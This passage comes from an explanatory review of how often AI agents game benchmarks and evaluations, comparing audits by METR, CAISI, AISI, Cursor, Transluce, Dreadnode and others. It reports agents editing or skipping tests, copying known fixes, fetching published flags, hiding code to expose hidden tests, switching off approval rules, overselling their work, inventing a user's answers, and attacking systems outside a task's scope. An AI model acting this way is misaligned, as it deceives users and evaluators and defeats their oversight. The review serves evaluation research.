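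That last change addresses one of the causes. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the task's scope. But agents also targeted outsiders in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI also had not told them to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for tools, because it had not thought such instructions necessary for models with safety training.

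It is unclear how far Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real, and AISI describes its evidence so far as mixed. In the package-registry incident, the model seems to have partly caused its own confusion. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single results from that run, without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely than the original agent to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic also built a simulated version of the incident and tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in it. They took seriously harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were correct, so the result may not carry over to real targets.

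### From cases to rates

Some of the 2026 cases come with a total, so a share can be calculated. The largest share is about 20,000 times the smallest.

| Runs or agents counted | Share that attacked or took seriously harmful action |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review, runs with possible internet access | 6 of 141,006 (0.004%) |
| AISI's test, all seven models | 10 of 122 (8%) |
| AISI's test, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 (21%) |
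| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated version of its own incident | about 80% |
| Agents on OpenAI's message board for at least four hours before the main attack | over 90% of 533 |

The models differ, but the rates vary mainly because the counted runs differ in how often they gave an agent both a reason and an opportunity to break the rules. Anthropic's 141,006 runs include many ordinary exercises, and a model that can solve an exercise has little reason to go outside the permitted scope. Anthropic's simulated version is a task that can only be solved by going outside that scope. The last row counts only agents that had already found a forbidden message board and stayed on it. None of these figures can be used as the rate at which agents game a normal benchmark.

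Impossible or broken tasks recur in case reports of specification gaming, including o1-preview's missing target and AISI's unsolvable exercise. But a list of such cases can't show that the broken task caused the gaming. That would also require knowing how many agents faced a broken task and simply gave up. OpenAI's data come closest to a comparison of solved and unsolved tasks. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Time may explain part of this difference, since OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part the longer they worked, and an agent that solves its task can stop early.

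Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, sees escalation in the cases, with agents moving to a more drastic route when evaluators close one. The two days after OpenAI replaced its server fit that pattern, but a trend over the years is harder to establish. The agents of 2026 were more capable than o1-preview, but they also worked for days where earlier agents worked for hours or less, often had internet access, and ran in far larger numbers. Evaluators were also looking harder. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* makes the related point that the number of known incidents depends on who audits. Companies that have reported nothing may have had no incidents or may not have looked for them.

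### Consequences

The Next Web also reports that OpenAI has accepted a 20% increase in computing costs for new safety monitoring, and that 15 US state attorneys general have ordered the company to preserve evidence from the Hugging Face incident. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the latter's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI also intends to have METR review its own case.

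## Reviews of coding agents' records

Reviewers can go through all the transcripts from an evaluation and count the runs that involved gaming. Unlike most case reports, these reviews give a rate, but the rates differ widely. CAISI found that no model it reviewed gamed more than about 1% of its runs on SWE-bench Verified. Jain, at Cursor, found that another model copied the fix in 63% of its passes on SWE-bench Pro.

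### o3 on two sets of tasks

METR's 2025 review of o3 shows how much the rate at which one model games its graders can vary between tasks. On HCAST, a collection of mainly software, machine-learning and security tasks, METR found gaming in 0.7% of o3's runs. On RE-Bench, where the model can read the scoring function, it found gaming in roughly 30% of runs, including every run of one task. These figures are for an early version of o3, but METR saw similar results with the released version.

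METR suggests that a visible scoring function is easier to bypass and may give the model the idea of bypassing it. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them in a different harness, so the comparison can't separate the effects of visibility, difficulty and harness.

METR also reviewed runs on the two benchmarks differently. On RE-Bench, its staff started from implausibly high scores. They couldn't do that on HCAST, because many of its tasks are pass-or-fail and a faked pass gets the same score as a real one. Instead, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet flag suspicious runs, which people then checked. METR thinks its counts may be significant underestimates. Still, the HCAST review would have had to miss about 98% of the gaming for o3 to have gamed HCAST as often as RE-Bench, so most of the difference in rates is probably real.

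METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knows of only one person who gamed a task the way the models do. However, people have simpler ways to cheat, and a few started their clock late. METR acknowledges that people might behave more like the models if they couldn't do this.

### Low counts on SWE-bench Verified

CAISI used a language model to search the transcripts of five models, each of which had attempted 498 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks once. People confirmed every case of successful gaming. The review found seven gamed passes in 2,490 runs (0.3%). Five were by o4-mini (1% of its runs), which had removed existing checks from the code or added special handling for the tested cases. The other two were by o3, which had read a newer version of the code. The review found none by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528.

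Attempts at gaming were more common than successes. o4-mini edited test files on eight tasks, and each of the other models did so on one or two. The edits changed the expected results, silenced errors or skipped failing tests, and the harness undid them all. o3 also tried and failed to make the tests load a newer copy of the library it was supposed to repair. If the harness had not undone the test edits, o4-mini's count of gamed passes could have more than doubled. A low rate of successful gaming can therefore partly result from good harness design.

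Claude Opus 4 came close to a third kind of gaming when it looked through some projects' version history and opened changes made after the issue it was working on, but CAISI found no run in which it read the fix. CAISI used old logs it had collected for other purposes, and it presents the figures as what its current tool detected, not as a definitive account of any model.

### Answers supplied by the harness

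The Meerkat study, published in April 2026, found more than 1,000 runs in which the developer's harness had supplied answers to the model, but confirmed only 28 cases in which the model itself had gamed the task. If the two groups were counted together, developers would be responsible for about 97% of the cases.

The two kinds need separate counts because one is evidence about the harness and the other about the model. A harness that puts answers into the agent's instructions can do so in run after run, so a thousand such runs may reflect one developer's decision. The model may be unable to tell that it shouldn't have the answers, and in a clean harness it would have to solve the task itself. When the model itself games a task, other users have reason to expect the same behavior from it.

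Both kinds make a score invalid. In the first case, whoever runs the leaderboard can inspect the harness and reject the submission. The second requires securing the grader, hiding the answer or training the model differently.

Evaluators may leave an answer in the test environment, where it is available but the model still has to find it. The SWE-bench Pro environments contained each project's full history, including the fix. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), the company Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had read the stored fix in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, while most other models had not.

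### Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro

Jain looked for fixes taken from the web as well as from the project's history. A language model read 731 transcripts, as many as the benchmark has public tasks, of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix. The model was shown the problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the run had passed. In 57% of all runs, the agent had found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In another 9%, it had taken the fix from the project's history. Among successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix in 63%.

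Jain doesn't mention any human check of these judgments, so the 63% depends on what one automated reviewer counted as retrieval. The second half of the study avoids that problem. Cursor built a sealed harness that removes the project's history until scoring and blocks internet access except to approved sources of software packages. It then reran the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. The table gives each model's scores at its highest listed effort setting, and the drops were calculated from unrounded scores.

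| Benchmark | Model | Standard harness | Sealed harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
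| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73% when the answers were out of reach, a much smaller drop than the 63% would suggest. Counting every retrieved pass as a failure would give a solve rate of 0.871 × (1 − 0.63), or about 32%. Assuming that the audited runs are the ones behind the 87.1%, about three-quarters of the retrieved fixes were for problems that the model could have passed anyway. The 63% is therefore a fair measure of how often the model retrieved fixes, but it greatly overstates how much they raised its score.

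Sealing the harness could also hurt honest work, since programmers use the web for documentation. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on each benchmark, which suggests that the restrictions did little such harm, unless newer models make more legitimate use of the web. This small loss is compatible with Datacurve's finding that Opus 4.6 read stored fixes, because a model gains no points by reading a fix it could have written itself.

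Gaming had a larger effect on comparisons between models. Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by about 15 points on SWE-bench Multilingual in the standard harness and by 6 in the sealed one, so about 60% of the apparent improvement depended on access to the answers. Composer 2.5 fell from slightly ahead of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 to behind all three in the sealed harness. Opus 4.8 lost 4 to 5 points at its three lower effort settings and 8 to 9 at the two highest. Cursor also noticed more gaming attempts when the prompt told the model to work without stopping.

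Cursor sells coding tools, trains Composer 2.5 and has its own private benchmark, so it benefits if customers distrust public scores. But in the study it published, its own model had the largest drop. Researchers at three Chinese institutions built a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro and found an effect of similar size. One of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 points after they closed the leaks, according to *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) on Daniel Vaughan's blog.

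Even the sealed scores reflect more than coding ability. If OpenAI is right about the share of broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, at least 3 of Opus 4.8's 73 points came from those tasks. A harness also can't prevent a model from using a fix it remembers from training. Endor Labs, a security company that tests whether agents can repair vulnerabilities, counts such recall as cheating, and it was the most common kind of cheating confirmed in the company's updated audit. Jain counts only answers that the agent retrieved during the run. A model that switched from looking up fixes to remembering them would therefore appear to cheat less in Jain's audit but not in Endor Labs'.

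Newer models seem to account for much of the gap between CAISI's 1% and Jain's 63%. Agents in both studies had internet access, but Jain's models were about a year newer, and Jain found a jump from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 on the same tasks in the same harness. OpenAI's models showed no comparable jump, so newer models do not always game more. CAISI divided by all runs and Jain by successful ones, but this explains little of the gap, since Opus 4.8 also retrieved the fix in more than half of all its runs.

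### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a score can depend on how evaluators treat gamed runs. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness, but it did not publish the rate. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

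The score in question is the 50% time horizon, whose calculation METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR first pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed; for some tasks it has to rely on estimates. An agent then makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs that may involve gaming, and several people review the flagged runs and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time a task takes:

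$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works. The agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

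METR calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not published |

Suppose the model tries to game all six runs of a 20-hour task. If METR counts them as failures, they pull the curve down at the long end. If it counts them as successes, the curve stays high. If it discards them, the task drops out of the data. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way. The remaining tasks give little evidence of where the model starts to fail, so the point where the curve crosses 50% can move a long way. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, a modest shift can multiply the horizon several times. The top of the interval,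 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Discarding gamed runs may also overstate an agent's ability. If the agent games mainly the tasks it cannot do honestly, discarding those runs removes mostly tasks it would have failed. Counting the runs as failures can understate ability, as it would for Opus 4.8 in Cursor's test. Even so, the true figure could be below 11.3 hours, because METR may have missed some gaming.

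Other disputes about the method are small by comparison. The choice between the first and third rules changes GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon by a factor of about 24, whereas METR's (2026) correction of a curve-fitting mistake in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The assumption fails between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult, but holds fairly well elsewhere. The uncertainty in GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate therefore probably depends mostly on how a few long tasks are scored, not on the shape of the curve.

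The 11.3-hour estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The other two estimates would put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead of both, but METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review METR's text before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

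An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, had shown the same problem on a smaller scale. Smith, in an AI-generated news article, reports that METR put its time horizon at about 5.7 hours if gaming counts as failure and about 13 hours if it counts as success.

METR has tested several later or comparable models in other ways. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 only 38 of its hardest software tasks and found them too few, or too easy, to set an upper limit on the model's ability. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks and did not try to assess its alignment. By November, METR (2026) was describing Claude Mythos 5.2 as substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of its performance on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly.

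METR then updated its time-horizon measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should help with the 16-hour ceiling, but it would still be unclear how to count a gamed run, and an agent that games many of the new tasks would leave the same gaps in the data.

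### Real coding sessions

Benchmarks don't show how agents behave when they work for users. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026 by the AI research organisation Transluce, examines 8,600 real coding sessions. More than half come from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's staff. Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent in most of the public sessions.

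Transluce looked for *overselling* and *monitor evasion*. Overselling means telling the user that the work is more complete, more successful or better tested than the agent's own records support. Monitor evasion means weakening or skipping a check on the work without the user's permission. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against detailed rules, which Transluce had revised after reading samples. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. During the revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol argued against the severe verdicts, and staff reviewed the disagreements.

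| Sessions | Overselling, all cases | Overselling, severe | Monitor evasion, all cases | Monitor evasion, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 34.7% | 1.8% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

In one severe case of overselling, an agent used a broken tool to ask its user questions and got back sixteen blank answers. The agent made up an answer to each question and saved the answers as the user's decisions. In a severe case of monitor evasion, the agent switched off a rule that required another person's approval, added its own code to the project's main version, and switched the rule back on. Agents often justified skipping a check by calling the change small or the shortcut pragmatic.

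The severe rates are low partly because Transluce used strict criteria and counted only what it could prove from the transcript. The rates for monitor evasion also include sessions with no check to evade, so the rate in sessions that had one must be higher than 14.7%. A few users can also strongly affect the results, and one person's sessions supplied almost half of the severe evasion cases in SWE-chat, possibly because that person had set unusually explicit rules for reviewing code. Transluce warns against using these data to compare models, since users gave them different work.

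OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is much lower than Transluce's 34.7%. Transformer reports that in about 0.25% of coding tasks taken from OpenAI's own employees, the model did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Ordinary overselling, such as reporting that a page works without having looked at it, makes up most of Transluce's figure, but OpenAI's definition leaves most of it out.

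These figures don't measure how often agents game graders. Real sessions usually aren't scored, and overselling misleads a person rather than a program. An agent can oversell correct work by claiming to have run tests that it never ran. Transluce also counts a skipped check even if the agent admits skipping it or the check was faulty, whereas CAISI would ask whether the agent received an undeserved pass. The two kinds of study overlap when an agent deletes or loosens a failing test. The SWE-bench Verified harness undoes that edit before grading, but in a user's project the edit can remain and let later faults through.

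## Reviews of capture-the-flag records

Transcripts of hacking exercises are harder to judge than coding transcripts because breaking into a computer is the assigned task. An agent that opens a flag file on the target server has solved the challenge, while one that opens a flag file on its own machine has probably found something the evaluators left there by mistake. The two actions look much alike in a long transcript, and only the task's scope and rules distinguish them. CAISI found that language models reviewing such transcripts wrongly flagged legitimate solutions, and became much more reliable when also shown the intended solution to each task.

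Published walkthroughs also complicate reviews, because benchmarks such as Cybench reuse challenges from past competitions, and players and organisers often post their solutions afterwards, sometimes with the flag. But reviewers can't count every web search as cheating. CAISI saw agents consult software documentation and, on cryptography challenges, a public database of factored numbers, and it considers both legitimate. It therefore decided to let agents on hacking tasks install software and reach a list of approved sites, while running its coding evaluations fully offline.

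### Answers found online

In its 2025 review, CAISI found four Cybench passes in which the agent had used a flag or walkthrough from the web, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. CAISI found none by the other nine models it lists, which were mostly older or weaker. The prompts had not told the agents that looking up solutions was forbidden.

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe the result as a lower bound of 0.3% of all Cybench runs, which implies a total of roughly 1,100 to 1,600 runs. Three language models scored each transcript, and according to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), a case counted only if their average confidence was at least 5 out of 10.

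Guessing the flag was far more common, though it never worked. Some models guessed in more than half of their runs. If CAISI had published an attempt rate that included guesses, it would have been above 50% for these models, based on the same transcripts that produced the 0.3% figure.

The Meerkat study, *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, covered newer models. Stein, Brown and colleagues audited 464 successful Cybench runs from a public collection, spanning all 40 tasks and 19 models, and classified 36 suspicious runs by hand. Nine were legitimate, and in 11 the agent tried to cheat, failed, and then solved the challenge itself. In the other 16 (3.4% of the successful runs), the agent cheated successfully, usually by fetching a walkthrough, an official solution or the flag. These 16 runs involved 13 tasks and four models.

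Stein and colleagues describe this as about four times as much cheating as earlier work had estimated. That ratio comes from comparing 16 cases with CAISI's four, but the two samples differ in size. The percentages aren't directly comparable either, because one is a share of passes and the other a share of all runs.

In the cases that Stein and colleagues describe in detail, the agents worked on the challenge before looking for an answer. GPT-5.3-Codex spent about 20 turns on a cryptography challenge before it searched for a walkthrough. GPT-5.4 spent more than 30 turns on another, considered whether to continue or find a published solution, and downloaded the organisers' solution. In a third run, GPT-5.4 worked out a successful attack but had no flag file on its machine to test it on, so it submitted the flag from a public walkthrough. The grader rejected that flag because the benchmark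 used a different one. Changing the flags in old challenges therefore prevents graders from accepting published flags, but agents can still copy the published method.

### The right effect by the wrong route

Agents more often succeeded in gaming graders that check for an effect on the target. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, several models produced the required effect without exploiting the intended vulnerability. GPT-4o, for example, flooded a server with random data. Hamin and Edelman report such passes in 4.8% of runs, 16 times the rate on Cybench.

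This higher rate probably reflects the tasks more than the models. The benchmark had only 15 tasks, and Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o found loopholes in the same few, so an agent didn't have to be one of the newest to find them. A flag is harder to game, because an agent that can't break in has to find the exact string somewhere else.

BountyBench, a benchmark of vulnerabilities in real software, has a similar weakness. In one type of task, the agent submits a script that should succeed against the vulnerable version of a program and fail against the repaired one. The grader checks only that the two results differ. Stein and colleagues found an agent that passed even though it couldn't get the program to run. Its script looked for the faulty line in the source code, then faked an attack without interacting with the program. In another run that passed, the installed version of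 a software library blocked the attack, so the agent replaced the library with an imitation that allowed it.

### Attempts under explicit rules

AISI's 2026 analysis counts attempts to cheat on hacking tasks that each had a defined scope and rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of its runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview.

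AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the language model that searched the transcripts may have missed some attempts. AISI's staff also read transcripts before publishing capability scores, and to the best of their knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in the published results. AISI therefore believes its scores are sound, although some of the attempts it caught may have succeeded.

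According to The Decoder, OpenAI's models mostly cheated by attacking systems other than the target or searching the internet for solutions, while Anthropic's more often got around the restrictions of their test environment. AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. Capability may matter more for whether cheating succeeds, since in CAISI's review only o3 and GPT-5, two of the most capable models it examined, passed Cybench tasks using answers found online.

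These five models are no longer the strongest. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two newer OpenAI models broke into a simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved. AISI did not plant a way into that network, so a reviewer has no intended route for comparison and must judge the agent's route by the scope and rules alone.

### Twenty-two models with and without warnings

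In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) report the highest published rates of specification gaming on capture-the-flag tasks. They work for Dreadnode, a security company that sells the platform they used for the study, so they have a commercial interest in showing that unaudited scores are unreliable. But the paper gives the counts for every model and task, so readers can check the arithmetic.

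The study tested 22 models from seven developers on the 23 Cybench tasks that the researchers class as medium difficulty. Thirteen of these are cryptography challenges. Each agent had a command line and dedicated tools for searching and reading the web, and could work for up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps. Each model attempted each task once under each of three prompts:

- The baseline prompt did not mention cheating.
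- The standard warning told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately, and not to search for the solution or read the flag from the test environment.
- The severe warning listed the forbidden actions, stated that the run was monitored, and threatened automatic failure even for a correct flag.

This gave 22 × 23 × 3 = 1,518 runs. Kouremetis and colleagues audited every run with a language model and a pattern-matching program, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. They then excluded one model's 23 runs under the standard warning because the model had stopped without doing anything in most of them.

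At baseline, the agents passed 210 of 506 runs, a pass rate of 41.5%. The audit found signs of gaming in 78 of those passes, or 37.1%, which left 132 clean ones. The solve rate is therefore

$$\frac{132}{506} = 0.415 \times (1 - 0.371) = 0.261$$

or 26.1%. Agents also tried to game another 89 runs and failed them anyway, which brings the attempt rate to 167 of 506, or 33.0%. Only DeepSeek's R1-0528 made no attempt, and it passed nothing at baseline either.

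| Measure | Baseline | Standard warning | Severe warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Attempt rate | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Gamed share of passes | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

The warnings worked well but did not stop all gaming. Under the severe warning, eight models still produced a total of 11 gamed passes, and six of those models produced one each. In seven runs, the agent referred to the rules before breaking them. For example, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a walkthrough, wrote that it should not read it, and opened it about 80 messages later, after its own attempts kept failing.

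In the blog version of *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) writes that the warnings increased cheating in four models. The paper rightly withdraws that claim. When Kouremetis and colleagues compared runs without any gaming, a model's result on the same task changed between prompts 18.9% of the time. They estimate that chance alone can shift a model's total by about four tasks out of 23, and most of the increases were smaller than that. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest increase. It tried to cheat on seven tasks at baseline and 16 under the standard warning. Even this could be chance when so many models are compared, and its sessions under that warning were also unusually long.

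The evidence that warnings push agents from one kind of gaming to another is also weak. Agents searched the web for solutions in 161 runs at baseline and 25 under the severe warning, while runs in which they looked for the flag in their own test environment rose from 15 to 20. Seven models searched their environment for the flag only after a severe warning. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the warnings may have redirected some of the cheating, but an increase of five runs out of 506 is small, and an agent that can't look up the answer may also spend longer searching its own machine.

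### How much the scores were inflated

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between the baseline pass rate and solve rate to cheating, and conclude that cheating inflated some models' scores by up to five times. Their own data suggest a smaller effect, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 could evidently solve many of the tasks they had gamed. GPT-5.4, the source of the fivefold figure, passed ten tasks at baseline, only two of them cleanly, but passed nine cleanly under the standard warning. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks at baseline, eight of them cleanly, and passed 20 cleanly under the warning.

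Part of the explanation is that the study counts a whole run as gamed if the agent searches for the challenge by name, even if the search returns nothing and the agent then solves the task unaided. Agents may also have looked up answers they could have worked out themselves. Across all the models, the solve rate with warnings was 34–36%, so access to answers probably accounts for about 6 or 7 points of the 41.5% pass rate, not 15. The true effect could be larger if some of the clean passes relied on walkthroughs memorised in training, which a transcript audit would probably miss.

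Gaming made much more difference on the hardest tasks. At baseline, agents passed three of the cryptography tasks 20 times, and every pass was gamed. With warnings, they had one clean pass in 129 runs. An evaluator who looked only at the baseline scores would have credited the models with an ability they almost entirely lacked. On an easier task, 14 of the 22 models passed at baseline and none tried to cheat.

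Published scores for hacking ability may contain the same error. Kouremetis and colleagues examined the documents that developers release with their models and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all evaluate hacking ability, but none report checking the results for cheating. Anthropic had described Cybench as saturated because Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of it. Under the severe warning, the same model had 17 clean passes in 23 runs, although it had only one 30-minute attempt per task, which is stricter than some evaluators' tests.

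### Why the estimates differ

| Review | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman, Cybench | gamed passes ÷ all runs | 0.3% |
| Stein and colleagues, Cybench | gamed passes ÷ all passes | 3.4% |
| Hamin and Edelman, CVE-Bench | gamed passes ÷ all runs | 4.8% |
| AISI, five models | attempts ÷ all runs | 7.8–14.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, severe warning | attempts ÷ all runs | 8.5% |
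| Kouremetis and colleagues, baseline | attempts ÷ all runs | 33.0% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, baseline | gamed passes ÷ all passes | 37.1% |

The lowest and highest figures both come from Cybench, and the published data allow a rough breakdown of the difference. Part of it comes from using different denominators. The 78 gamed passes are 15.4% of all runs, which is still about 50 times CAISI's 0.3%.

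The choice of tasks can explain only a little more of the difference between the two rates. CAISI used all 40 tasks, and Dreadnode used 23 of them. Even if Dreadnode had run the other 17 and found no gaming, its rate would have been about 8.9%, or 30 times CAISI's.

The effect of the definition is harder to estimate. Stein and colleagues left out the 11 passes in which an agent tried to cheat and then solved the challenge itself. Dreadnode's rules would probably include them, which would raise the count from 16 to 27, or from 3.4% to 5.8% of passes. If the definition made a similar difference between CAISI and Dreadnode, their figures would still differ by a factor of about 17.

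Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that earlier evaluations may have found less cheating because their prompts already discouraged it. This can't explain CAISI's low figure, since CAISI's prompts did not forbid looking up Cybench solutions.

Newer models, easier web access, and any cases that CAISI's reviewers missed probably explain most of the remaining gap. Agents in both studies could reach the internet, but CAISI's had to use the command line or their own code. Dreadnode's had a search tool, which made looking things up easier and may have implied that it was allowed. The data can't separate these causes. R1-0528 is the only model in both studies, and neither found it gaming a pass, but it passed only two of its 69 runs in Dreadnode's test.

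The gap between AISI and Dreadnode is easier to explain, because both counted attempts and three models appear in both studies.

| Model | AISI | Dreadnode, baseline | Dreadnode, standard warning | Dreadnode, severe warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |

On average, these models attempted to cheat in 41% of Dreadnode's baseline runs, 20% of runs with the standard warning and 6% of runs with the severe one. AISI's average of about 12% falls between the two warnings, as one might expect, since its evaluation had rules. Dreadnode's baseline runs had no rule, so many of the searches in them would not have counted as cheating under AISI's definition. The comparison is rough because the two organisations used different tasks and each Dreadnode percentage for a single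 model rests on only 23 runs, so one run changes it by more than four points.

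## Benchmarks built to measure gaming

Reviews of existing transcripts compare models unevenly, because some tasks offer more opportunity to cheat than others, and a reviewer has to decide afterwards which runs were gamed. Some researchers therefore build tasks to measure gaming, giving every model the same opportunity and deciding in advance what counts as taking it. Some of these tasks have no honest solution, so every pass is gamed. They test what an agent does when it is stuck. Others can be solved honestly but also contain a shortcut, to test whether the agent cheats when it doesn't need to.

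### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming-contest problems, with the tests changed to contradict the task descriptions. The *one-off* version changes the expected result of one test so that, for example, a function that should return 2 for some input must return 3 to pass. The *conflicting* version keeps the original test and adds a copy that expects a different result, so no consistent program can pass both.

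The instructions told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that contradicted the description. An agent that obeyed would score 0%. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran those tests on the correct fix and on the unrepaired code, and discarded any task whose tests either version passed (8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones). They didn't do this for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

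Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, o3 passed 49%, and the average for all eight models was 38%.

GPT-5 may have gamed LiveCodeBench less than SWE-bench partly because contest problems define the right answer exactly. SWE-bench issues are informal, and OpenAI's audit found many tests that require details the issue leaves out. An agent that has learned to treat the tests as part of the specification could follow an altered test in good faith. But good faith can't explain a pass on a conflicting task, where two tests contradict each other and the agent has to get around one of them. The 54% on conflicting tasks is therefore better evidence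 of deliberate gaming than the 76%. Agents also had more tools on SWE-bench, which may have contributed to the higher rate of gaming there.

Agents passed by editing the tests, adding special cases for the tested inputs, returning objects that compare as equal to anything, or giving a different answer each time a test repeated the same call. GPT-5 and o3 used each of these methods in more than 14% of their gamed passes on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their gamed passes. The ordinary SWE-bench harness would have undone those edits before grading.

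Every pass on these tasks is gamed, so researchers can count the cases without reading transcripts. But the pass rate misses failed attempts to cheat. An agent that tries to cheat but lacks the skill gets the same score as one that stops and reports the faulty test.

### Shortcuts beside an honest solution

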